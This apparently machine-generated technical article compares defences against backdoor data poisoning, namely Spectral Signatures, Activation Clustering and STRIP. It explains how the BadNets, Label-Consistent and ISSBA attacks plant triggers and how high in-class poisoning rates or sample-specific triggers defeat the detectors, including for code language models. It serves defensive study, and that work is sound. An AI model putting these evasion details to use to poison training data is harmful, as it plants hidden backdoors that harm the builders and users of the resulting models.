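# Detecting Poisoned Training Samples: Spectral Signatures, STRIP, SCP and PSBD Compared

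## Poisoned training samples, four attacks, and how detectors are scored

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model predict a class chosen by an attacker whenever the input contains a certain pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the chosen class is the target class. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the now-standard example in *BadNets*. They built a road-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs but classified them as speed-limit signs when a small sticker was attached. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

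An attacker can plant such a rule without touching the model, by adding or altering some of the images it learns from. These images are called poisoned samples, or poisons. Attackers have this opportunity because dataset builders routinely collect data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. They also cite a survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

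Since 2018, researchers have proposed several detectors to find poisoned samples before they do harm. Spectral Signatures (2018) and its successors flag samples that are outliers in a network's internal features. STRIP (2019), SCP (2023) and PSBD (2024) disturb the image or the network and flag samples whose predictions hardly change.

### How training data plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the $N$ images of the training set, where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large if the network gives a low probability to the label $y$ that came with the image:

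$$\min_\theta \; \frac{\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_N), y_N)}{N}$$

Poisoned samples enter this sum in the same way as any other sample. Suppose an attacker takes a hundred pictures of ships, cats and trucks, adds the same small mark to each, and labels them all "bird". Only the mark predicts the label, and it is easy to learn, so the network learns to associate it with "bird". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) note in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the usual training procedure gives more weight to images the network currently gets wrong, so a sample that is hard to classify affects the parameters more than an easy one.

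The owner will test the model on clean images, so the attack must not noticeably reduce accuracy on them. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attacker also wants a high attack success rate, which is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. In the same experiments, this rate was above 99.9%.

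Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. They found that about 75 poisons, or 0.15% of the training images, were enough for it to work.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who trains the network for the victim and can change the training procedure at will. Detectors of poisoned samples address a weaker attacker. The assumptions in *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) suit most of this work. The attacker can poison the data but cannot observe the training. The defender controls the training completely and can choose any network, but does not know whether the training set contains poisoned samples, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target.

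### What the detector is asked to do

A detector takes a suspect training set and returns a list of samples to remove. The defender usually trains a network on the whole suspect set first, because the signs that identify poisoned samples appear in the trained network. The defender then discards the flagged samples and trains again on the rest. Some methods also need a small set of clean samples from a trusted source. PSBD, for example, uses unlabelled clean images amounting to 5% of the training set size, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

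Two other tasks resemble this one, and the literature sometimes conflates them. In the first, the defender receives a trained model without its training data and must determine whether it contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early method for this task, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign arbitrary images to each class. An unusually small change suggests a trigger. The output is a judgment about the model, possibly with a reconstruction of the trigger, but not a list of poisoned samples.

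The other task is to screen inputs at run time, when a defender must decide whether to trust each image as it reaches a deployed model. STRIP and SCP both come from this setting. A defender can also apply such a screen to the training set, but the network has already fitted those images, clean and poisoned alike, which may make its predictions on both unusually stable. On the other hand, the defender has more time and can compare every sample with the rest of its class.

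### Latent representations

A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad a_0 = x$$

The entries of $a_i$ are the activations of that layer's neurons. A final step turns the last of these vectors into class probabilities. Gu and colleagues' digit classifier turned an image of 784 pixels into a vector of 512 activations, and then turned that vector into ten probabilities. The vector of 512 activations is the image's latent representation. The term can refer to the activations of any inner layer, but in work on detection it usually means those of the last layer before the final step.

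This vector is the classifier's only input, so it must contain whatever information decides the label, including information about the trigger. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison because two photographs of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. Goldblum and colleagues say researchers therefore moved from looking for outliers among images to looking for outliers among latent representations, where clean and poisoned samples should differ more.

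Gu and colleagues found early evidence for this in their road-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons unaffected. This separation is close to ideal for a detector, but it came from one attack that used a conspicuous sticker and wrong labels, and later attackers changed both.

### Four attacks

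Attacks differ first in whether they change the labels of the poisoned samples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker replaces each poisoned sample's correct label with the target class. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample keeps a label that fits its content. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses the same division. Of the four attacks that matter most here, BadNets, TrojanNN and ISSBA are dirty-label, and Label-Consistent is clean-label.

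BadNets is the oldest and simplest of the four attacks. The attacker stamps the same small patch in the same place on each poisoned image and changes its label. Li and colleagues tested PSBD on a CIFAR-10 version whose patch is a three-by-three-pixel checkerboard in the bottom right corner. The patch covers only 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so comparing whole images reveals little, and the attack needs very few samples. BadNets is easier to detect in other ways, because all the poisons share one pattern and their labels are obviously wrong. Turner and colleagues planted 100 such poisons in CIFAR-10, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, and used it to rank the whole set by loss. They found about 20 of the poisons, visibly mislabelled, among the 300 most suspicious images.

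TrojanNN, which Liu and colleagues published in 2018, replaces the arbitrary patch with a computed one. The attacker chooses neurons in a trained network and generates a trigger that strongly activates them. The original attack targets a finished model. As Goldblum and colleagues describe it, the attacker retrains a few layers on artificial data and never needs the victim's training set. A detector of poisoned samples would then have nothing to inspect. In the PSBD experiments, Li and colleagues use a training-set version, adding the generated trigger to images and changing their labels to the target class.

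TrojanNN poisons may be difficult to detect because the trigger may act through features that ordinary images also use. In the latent representation, a poisoned sample could then look like a strong example of something familiar, whereas a BadNets patch would stand out as foreign. It is uncertain how much this applies to the training-set version of the attack, because the defender trains a new network that may not contain the neurons the attacker designed the trigger to activate.

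Label-Consistent began from the observation that human inspection would expose a dirty-label attack. Turner and colleagues first tried putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, but even with a quarter of that class poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape gains little in training from learning the trigger in the corner. They therefore distorted each poisoned image slightly before adding the trigger, which made its natural features harder to learn but left its label correct to a human eye. With this change, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50% on half the classes.

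They also checked this explanation. During training, the network's loss on the poisoned images was similar to its loss on clean images, or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same poisoned images, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network was classifying these birds by the trigger.

Label-Consistent removes the plainest clue for a detector, since no label is wrong. The poisons also come from the target class, so they start out with more in common with their clean neighbours than a truck relabelled as a bird has with real birds. The remaining clues are the distortion and the heavy dependence on the trigger.

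ISSBA removes a different clue, the trigger shared by every poison. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, that the main defences of the time, including STRIP, depended on earlier attacks using the same trigger throughout. In ISSBA, a separate network hides a short text string in each image as faint noise over the whole picture. The noise depends on both the image and the string, so no two poisons carry the same pattern. Formally, the attack is sample-specific when $T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j))$ for any two different images, where $G(x)$ is the poisoned version of image $x$ and $T(G(x))$ is the trigger it contains. The labels change as in BadNets. Some papers call the attack SSBA.

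So a detector that searches for a recurring patch, or for one small region that decides the prediction, should struggle with ISSBA. The poisons may still have something in common, because the network has to learn one rule that covers all of them. This rule is rather broad. In *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, a 2022 benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues observed that a model with this backdoor is likely to respond to many other strings of the same length that were not used in training. Triggers that differ in every pixel may therefore still produce similar latent representations, and Li and colleagues' argument about shared triggers is stronger for methods that work on pixels than for those that work on features.

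None of the four attacks uses cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. Some later attacks add them to weaken the traces that poisoning leaves.

### Global and in-class poisoning rates

The global poisoning rate is the number of poisons divided by the size of the whole training set. Papers usually report this rate, but many detectors examine one class at a time. For those detectors, the relevant figure is the in-class poisoning rate, which is the number of poisons divided by the number of samples labelled with the target class. The in-class rate can be very different from the global rate.

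CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. Take a dirty-label attack at a global rate of 10%, which means 5,000 poisons, and let the attacker pick them at random from the whole set. About 500 of them belonged to the target class already. The other 4,500 arrive from elsewhere with a new label. The target class now holds 9,500 samples, of which 5,000 are poisons:

$$\frac{5{,}000}{4{,}500 + 5{,}000} \approx 53\%$$

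Here, a modest global rate makes the poisons a majority of their class. (If the attacker takes all 5,000 from the other nine classes, the share is exactly half.) At a global rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about 9%, so the poisons are a minority. Any method that treats the poisons as outliers within their class faces a quite different problem in the two cases.

The gap widens with more classes. Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on 100,000 images in 200 classes, again at a global rate of 10%. Each class had 500 images, and the target class received nearly 10,000 more, so about 96% of it was poisoned. Wu and colleagues used a global rate of only 0.1% when they ran BadNets on a dataset with 1,000 classes, so that the poisoned images would not greatly outnumber the clean images in the target class.

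Clean-label attacks poison only images from the target class, so on CIFAR-10 the in-class rate is ten times the global rate. The 300 poisons that Turner and colleagues used in several experiments were 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set. A global rate of 10% would poison every image in the class. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the network came to depend entirely on the trigger and misclassified all clean images of the target class, so the backdoor was hardly hidden. If a Label-Consistent attack is listed at 10% on CIFAR-10, readers should check whether that rate refers to the target class or the whole training set.

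### True positives, false positives and precision

Detectors generally give each sample a score and flag those on one side of a threshold. The two usual measures of the result are

- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of poisons that the detector flags;
- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean samples that it flags.

A looser threshold raises both TPR and FPR, so some authors also report the area under the curve that the two rates trace as the threshold moves. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half.

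Neither rate depends on how common poisons are, and this makes a pair of good-looking numbers easy to misread. Precision, the share of flagged samples that really are poisons, does depend on it. With a global poisoning rate $\rho$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho \cdot \text{TPR}}{\rho \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\rho)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Take an invented detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 10%, and apply it to training sets of 50,000 images.

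| Poisons in the set | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,800 | 4,500 | 52% | 200 |
| 500 (1%) | 480 | 4,950 | 9% | 20 |
| 75 (0.15%) | 72 | about 4,990 | 1.4% | 3 |

The detector has the same TPR and FPR in all three rows. In the last row, the defender discards nearly 5,000 good images to remove 72 poisoned ones, and someone checking the flagged images by hand would look at about 70 for each poison. A detector with an FPR of 10% also flags 10% of the images when the set contains no poisons, which is presumably the case for most training sets.

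The 200 poisons that remain in the first row are more than the 75 that Turner and colleagues used to plant a working BadNets backdoor in the same dataset. With a TPR of 96%, the attack may therefore fail or succeed again after retraining, depending on how many poisons there were at the start. To find out which, the defender has to retrain on the filtered set and measure the attack success rate.

FPR also averages over classes, so it doesn't show which classes the removed clean images came from. In the CIFAR-10 example with 5,000 randomly chosen poisons, a crude rule that deletes the entire target class would remove every poison, for a TPR of 100%, and 4,500 of the 45,000 clean images, for an FPR of 10%. This rule has higher precision and TPR than the invented detector in the table, at the same FPR, but it would leave the retrained network with no clean images of birds to learn from.

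## 2018: Spectral Signatures and outliers in the latent representation

Two papers from 2018 turned the search for outliers among latent representations into working detectors. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) scores each sample by how far it lies from the rest of its class in one particular direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits each class into two clusters and tests whether one of them consists of poisoned samples. Both methods first train a network on the suspect data, and neither needs trusted clean samples.

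Tran and colleagues expected poisoned images to stand out in the latent representation because the trigger alone is enough to predict the target class. Training therefore favours inner layers that amplify the trigger, and a single altered pixel can end up dominating the latent vector. They tested this on a class with 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. Their score clearly separated the two groups when applied to the latent vectors, but the groups overlapped when it was applied to the raw pixels. Simpler measurements of the latent vectors, such as their length or their projection on a random direction, did not separate the groups well enough.

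### The algorithm

The defender chooses an inner layer and supplies an upper bound $K$ on the number of poisoned samples in a class. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole suspect training set.
2. Take all $n$ samples with one label and record their latent vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$.
3. Compute the class mean $\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$ and subtract it from each vector.
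4. Find the direction in which the centred vectors spread out most. This is the unit vector
$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot u\big)^2$$
5. Give each sample the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the $1.5K$ samples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining samples.

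The vector $v$ is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred latent vectors, or equivalently the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix. The name "spectral signature" comes from the spectrum of the covariance matrix, its set of eigenvalues.

The bound $K$ is hard to set because a defender usually doesn't know how many poisons there are. The factor of 1.5 allows for some clean samples among the highest scores, but it can't make up for a bad guess. If the defender sets $K$ at 100 and the class contains 250 poisons, the algorithm removes 150 samples and leaves at least 100 poisons behind. If $K$ is too high, it discards clean images. It also removes the same number of samples from every class without determining whether any class is poisoned, which largely explains the method's low scores in a 2025 comparison.

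### Why a wide gap between the groups is enough

To explain when the method works, Tran and colleagues treat a poisoned class as a mixture of two distributions of latent vectors, $D$ for the clean samples and $W$ for the poisons. With an in-class poisoning rate of $\varepsilon$, the whole class follows the distribution $F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$. Let $\mu_F$ be its mean and $v$ the top eigenvector of its covariance. Then $D$ and $W$ are $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if some threshold $t > 0$ satisfies

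$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|\langle X-\mu_F, v\rangle| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

Few clean samples then lie beyond the threshold, and few poisoned samples lie within it. If 5% of the class is poisoned, a cut at $t$ would give a TPR above 95% and an FPR below 5% within the class.

Their main lemma gives a condition for this. Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and that $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The groups are separable if the distance between their means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfies

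$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

This means a gap of about 11 standard deviations for an in-class rate of 5%, and more than 24 for 1%. Tran and colleagues did not try to minimize the constant, and a smaller gap would be enough for well-behaved data. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is more informative, since it implies that a smaller group of poisons must lie further away to be found.

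The proof first shows that $v$ points roughly from one group to the other. Writing $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$ for the gap, the covariance of the mixture is

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The first two terms describe the spread within each group and together contribute at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The last term contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the gap and nothing at right angles to it. If the last term's contribution is much larger than $\sigma^2$, the direction of greatest spread must lie close to the gap. When few samples are poisoned, $\varepsilon$ is small, so the last term stays dominant only if $\|\Delta\|$ is larger.

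The last step is to show that the projection on $v$ separates the samples. The overall mean lies $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the clean centre and $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$ from the poisons' centre, so it is closer to the larger group. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most $1/c^2$ of any group lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its centre. If the gap between the centres is wide enough, most clean samples therefore fall below some threshold and most poisons fall above it.

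The published proof contains a slip at this point. The two centres differ in their distance from the overall mean by $(1-2\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$, but the proof uses the full gap. With the missing factor restored, the same argument requires

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \geq \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\right)$$

The bracket is about 6 when $\varepsilon$ is 5%, so the lemma's constant is adequate for rates up to 5%. The bracket rises to 26 at an in-class rate of 30% and to 102 at 40%. At 50%, no gap is wide enough.

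### A worked example, with few poisons and with many

For example, a class might have eight clean samples with two-dimensional latent vectors, two at each of the points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. An attacker adds one poisoned sample at $(10,1)$ and another at $(10,-1)$, so 20% of the class is poisoned.

The mean of the ten samples is $(2,0)$. After subtracting it, the clean samples have first coordinates of $-1$, $-2$ or $-3$, and both poisons have 8. The squared first coordinates add up to 164 and the squared second coordinates to 6, while the cross terms cancel. The direction of greatest spread is therefore the horizontal axis, $v = (1,0)$, and the scores are 1, 4 or 9 for the clean samples and 64 for the poisons. With $K = 2$, the algorithm removes three samples: the two poisons and one of the clean samples originally at $(-1,0)$.

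Suppose the attacker adds more poisoned samples, half at each of the same two points. The clean samples stay where they are, but the class mean moves towards the poisoned samples.

| Poisons | In-class rate | Class mean | Scores of clean samples | Score of each poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | (2, 0) | 1 to 9 | 64 |
| 8 | 50% | (5, 0) | 16 to 36 | 25 |
| 12 | 60% | (6, 0) | 25 to 49 | 16 |

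With 12 poisons, every clean sample has a higher score than every poison. A defender who removes the eight highest-scoring samples deletes all the clean samples and keeps all the poisons.

In general, the score at the poisons' centre divided by the score at the clean centre is

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

provided that $v$ lies along the gap. For 250 poisons among 5,000 clean images, the ratio is 400. At the in-class rate of 53% that a global rate of 10% can produce on CIFAR-10, it falls to 0.81. The score is then almost useless, and slightly misleading. In a class that is 96% poison, like the one in the ISSBA experiment with 200 classes, the clean centre would score around 500 times higher than the poisons' centre.

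Spectral Signatures finds the smaller of two groups, whether it is poisoned or clean. Removing the samples with the lowest scores instead would help only if the defender already knew that poisons were in the majority, which can't be determined from the scores. Tran and colleagues exclude this case by requiring $\varepsilon < 1/2$, and their CIFAR-10 experiments stay far below that limit. The reversal under a poisoned majority follows from the geometry, not from their experiments.

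### The original experiments on CIFAR-10

In each experiment, Tran and colleagues took images from one class, added a coloured pixel, a small X or a small L, and relabelled them as another class. They added 250 or 500 of these images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class. They call these rates 5% and 10%, but the poisoned images make up 4.8% and 9.1% of the images with the target label, and about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set.

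"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" uses latent vectors from a late layer of a trained ResNet, a common type of image classifier. The table shows four of the eight attacks in the paper's main results. Its last column shows how often a network trained on clean data assigns the same triggered test images to the target class, which is the lowest rate a defence could reasonably aim for.

| Target class | Poisons added | Attack success before removal | Poisons left | Attack success after retraining | Clean-trained network |
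|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The method removed every poison in nine of the 16 main runs. In all 16, the attack success after retraining was within one percentage point of the clean-trained network's. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%. Even the 57 poisons left in the first row were too few to restore the backdoor.

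The method missed more poisons when the network had learned the backdoor poorly. In the main results, it removed every poison in all eight runs with an attack success above 95%, but left up to 57 when the attack was less successful and so less useful to the attacker. The singular values fit this pattern. Adding planes labelled as birds raised the largest singular value of the class from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding cars labelled as cats raised it more, from 1,017 to 1,884, and fewer of those poisons remained.

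Greater variety among the clean images could make the poisons harder to detect, since the condition for separability compares the gap between the two groups with the spread within each. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets" and repeated the attack, with cars labelled as pets in some runs and pets labelled as cars in others. At most six poisons remained in any of the 16 runs.

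It is unclear from these results how many clean images the algorithm removed. The experiments use the same symbol for the true number of poisoned images and the defender's bound on it, so the algorithm seems to have had the correct number. With $K = 250$, it would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images would be clean, for an FPR of 7% or more. With $K = 500$, the FPR would be at least 14%. However, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, say that the original evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class. If the defense removed images only from that class, the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence of how cleaning all ten would affect the model.

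In *SPECTRE*, a successor to Spectral Signatures, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the earlier method failed with between 64 and 256 single-pixel poisons because the top direction followed natural variation among the clean images.

All the poisoned images in the original experiments were also mislabelled. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a 2019 paper on debugging image classifiers, points out that Spectral Signatures detects odd samples within a class rather than the trigger. A plane labelled as a bird is odd with or without the trigger pixel, so the method may partly be detecting mislabelled images.

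Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested Spectral Signatures on poisons with correct labels and no visible trigger. For each pair of classes, they gave the detector 800 clean and 100 poisoned images, specified the target class, and let it remove 135 images. It found none of the poisons in eight of the ten pairs, and found 8 and 55 in the other two. This was a hard test for a method that relies on training to amplify the trigger, because they retrained only the final layer of an already trained network, so the latent vectors came from layers that had never been trained on the poisons.

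### Activation Clustering

Chen and colleagues start from a similar idea. A poisoned network may classify both a clean speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but the clean sign activates neurons for speed-limit signs, while the stop sign activates neurons for stop signs and for the sticker. The latent vectors of the class should therefore form two groups.

The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer, one class at a time. Distances become less informative when vectors have very many entries, so it reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which describes data as a mixture of statistically independent sources. It then applies 2-means clustering, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments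 stop changing.

2-means splits every class in two, whether it contains poisons or not, so the method needs a further test. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Exclusionary reclassification** trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of samples that the new network assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The cluster counts as poisoned if $l/p < 1$. A network that has never seen the trigger should recognise a relabelled stop sign as a stop sign.
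- **Relative size** uses the fact that clean classes tend to split fairly evenly. The defender decides the largest share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned and flags any cluster smaller than that.
- **The silhouette score** measures how distinct the clusters are. For a sample at average distance $a$ from its own cluster and $b$ from the other, it equals $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A low average suggests an arbitrary division of one group. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, above which the smaller cluster counts as poisoned.

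Chen and colleagues compared the tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version, from datasets of handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. They obtained the following ranges.

| Measurement | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| $l/p$ after reclassification | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315 |
| Share of samples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |

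Only exclusionary reclassification leaves a wide margin between the two columns, and Chen and colleagues recommend it, although it requires training another network. Later comparisons have often preferred the size rule, which does not. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), for example, removes any cluster with less than 35% of its class. This threshold would flag two of the ten clean classes above and delete 30% of the images in those two. The rule would also fail at high poisoning rates. If the clusters matched the clean and poisoned images, it would remove nothing when poisons made up 50% of a class, and at 70% it would delete the clean images.

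Exclusionary reclassification might still indicate poisoning in that situation. A network retrained without the poisoned cluster should assign the poisoned images to their original classes. A network retrained without the clean cluster would learn the target class only from triggered images, so it would probably misclassify the clean ones. Both clusters would then look poisoned, and the defender would have to inspect them.

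The clustering itself was almost perfect in Chen and colleagues' original tests. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, it assigned 99.97% of samples to the correct group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on road signs with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned, or on film reviews with 10%. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and drawing poisons from several classes, made almost no difference.

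Once the defender knows the poisoned samples and their original classes, they can correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. On the digits, this took 14 passes over the corrected samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole set. Continuing training on the corrected samples reduced the error on a test set of clean and triggered images from about a third to below 2% in every class.

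All these attacks used conspicuous triggers and wrong labels on fairly simple data. Chen and colleagues attribute their method's success to poisons largely resembling their source class, which the network must still distinguish from the target class. They had no clean-label attack to test this on. In such an attack, a poisoned image labelled "bird" really does show a bird, so it has no other source class to resemble. Small triggers can also be a problem for clustering. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), latent vectors of clean and poisoned samples don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures removed most such poisons in its original experiments, perhaps because it only needs to rank samples, not separate them into two distinct clusters.

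### More than one direction, and other settings

Most later changes to Spectral Signatures came from research on models of program code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attacked networks that suggest a name for a piece of code. Their triggers were lines of dead code, which never run and so don't change what the program does. Some attacks inserted the same lines every time, and others generated them at random from a set of rules.

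A trigger like this can affect the latent vector in several directions, and the single top direction was often not enough to find it. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore replaced $v$ with the top $k$ singular vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and defined the score as the length of the projection on all of them:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v_j\big)^2}$$

With $k=1$, this ranks samples exactly as the original method does. They chose $k=10$, although adding directions did not always improve the results. They also ranked the whole training set together, because their networks produce sequences of words and have no fixed classes.

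The choice of latent vector mattered at least as much. In the code2seq network, with a fixed trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, the averaged encoder output found only 17.6% of the poisons. Vectors from a later stage, where the network selects relevant parts of the code for each output word, found 96.9%, and the attack success rate after retraining fell to 2.2%. With random dead code, the later vectors found 96.0% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time. The training set had about 490,000 clean samples, so the 4% that went undetected was roughly 1,000 poisons.

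Later studies adopted $k=10$ and a removal budget of 1.5 times the poisoning rate as standard settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined whether these were good choices. They attacked CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models that summarise Python code, with three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They tried 28 versions of the defence against each of the nine attacks, varying the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the latent vectors, and whether they removed 10% or 15% of the data. For each of the 252 resulting settings, they retrained the model and measured the attack success.

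Le and colleagues conclude that the standard settings were not the best in six of the nine cases. In their results, other settings gave a lower attack success in only five, but some of the differences are large. With random dead code at a rate of 5%, attack success after retraining was 100% with the standard settings and 4.3% with the best ones. At a rate of 10%, it was still 99% with the best settings.

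They recommend many singular vectors for low poisoning rates and few for high ones. The evidence for using many at low rates is strong. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the average attack success after removal was 98% with one to three vectors and 11% with ten or more. At 5% and 10%, using fewer vectors lowered the average by only 6 and 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margins of error. The fixed removal shares also made the low rate easier to defend against, since the defender removed at least ten samples for every poisoned sample at 1% and at most 1.5 at 10%.

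A defender could not easily repeat this search for the best settings, because measuring attack success requires triggered test inputs and the defender doesn't know the trigger. Le and colleagues propose a measure that takes less computation, the share of the remaining samples that are clean. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for the TPR. This makes sense because, at a given TPR, more poisons remain when there were more to begin with. But calculating it requires knowing which samples are poisons, so it is useful to researchers who plant their own backdoors but not to a defender with a suspect dataset.

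*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, changes the cut-off. It flags samples whose scores lie well above the class mean instead of removing a fixed number. The defender no longer has to guess how many poisons there are, but the rule still works only if the poisons score higher than the clean samples. The gap is sometimes small. When *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tested Spectral Signatures on code-completion models with 350 million parameters, many clean samples were among the highest-scoring. Discarding the highest-scoring 2% of the training data removed more than half of the poisons for all but one of the attacks.

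## 2019: STRIP and the entropy of blended inputs

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering compare each sample with the rest of its class, so they can fail when most of that class is poisoned. STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks each image on its own. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed it to screen images as they reach a deployed model.

STRIP uses the main strength of a backdoor to detect it. A good trigger works on any image, so it should still work when another picture is blended into that image. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that classified any handwritten digit as a 7 if it had a small square in the corner. They took an image of an 8 and blended it in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The predicted digit varied from blend to blend without the square but was always 7 with it.

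### The score and the threshold

The defender needs a trained network and a small set of clean images, which can be unlabelled. To test an image $x$, the defender takes these steps.

1. Draw $N$ clean images $z_1, \dots, z_N$ at random and blend each with $x$, pixel by pixel, to make the copies $x^{(n)} = \alpha x + \beta z_n$ with fixed weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the probabilities $y_{n,1}, \dots, y_{n,M}$ that it gives to the $M$ classes.
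3. Compute the Shannon entropy of each copy's prediction,
$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$
4. Average over the copies to get the score $H(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$.
5. Flag $x$ if $H(x)$ is at or below a threshold $t$.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\log_2 M$, when all $M$ classes are equally likely. With ten classes, the maximum is 3.32 bits.

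To set the threshold, the defender scores clean images and chooses a false rejection rate (FRR), which is the FPR under another name. The false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered images that pass the screen, is one minus the TPR. Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

$$t = \mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FRR})$$

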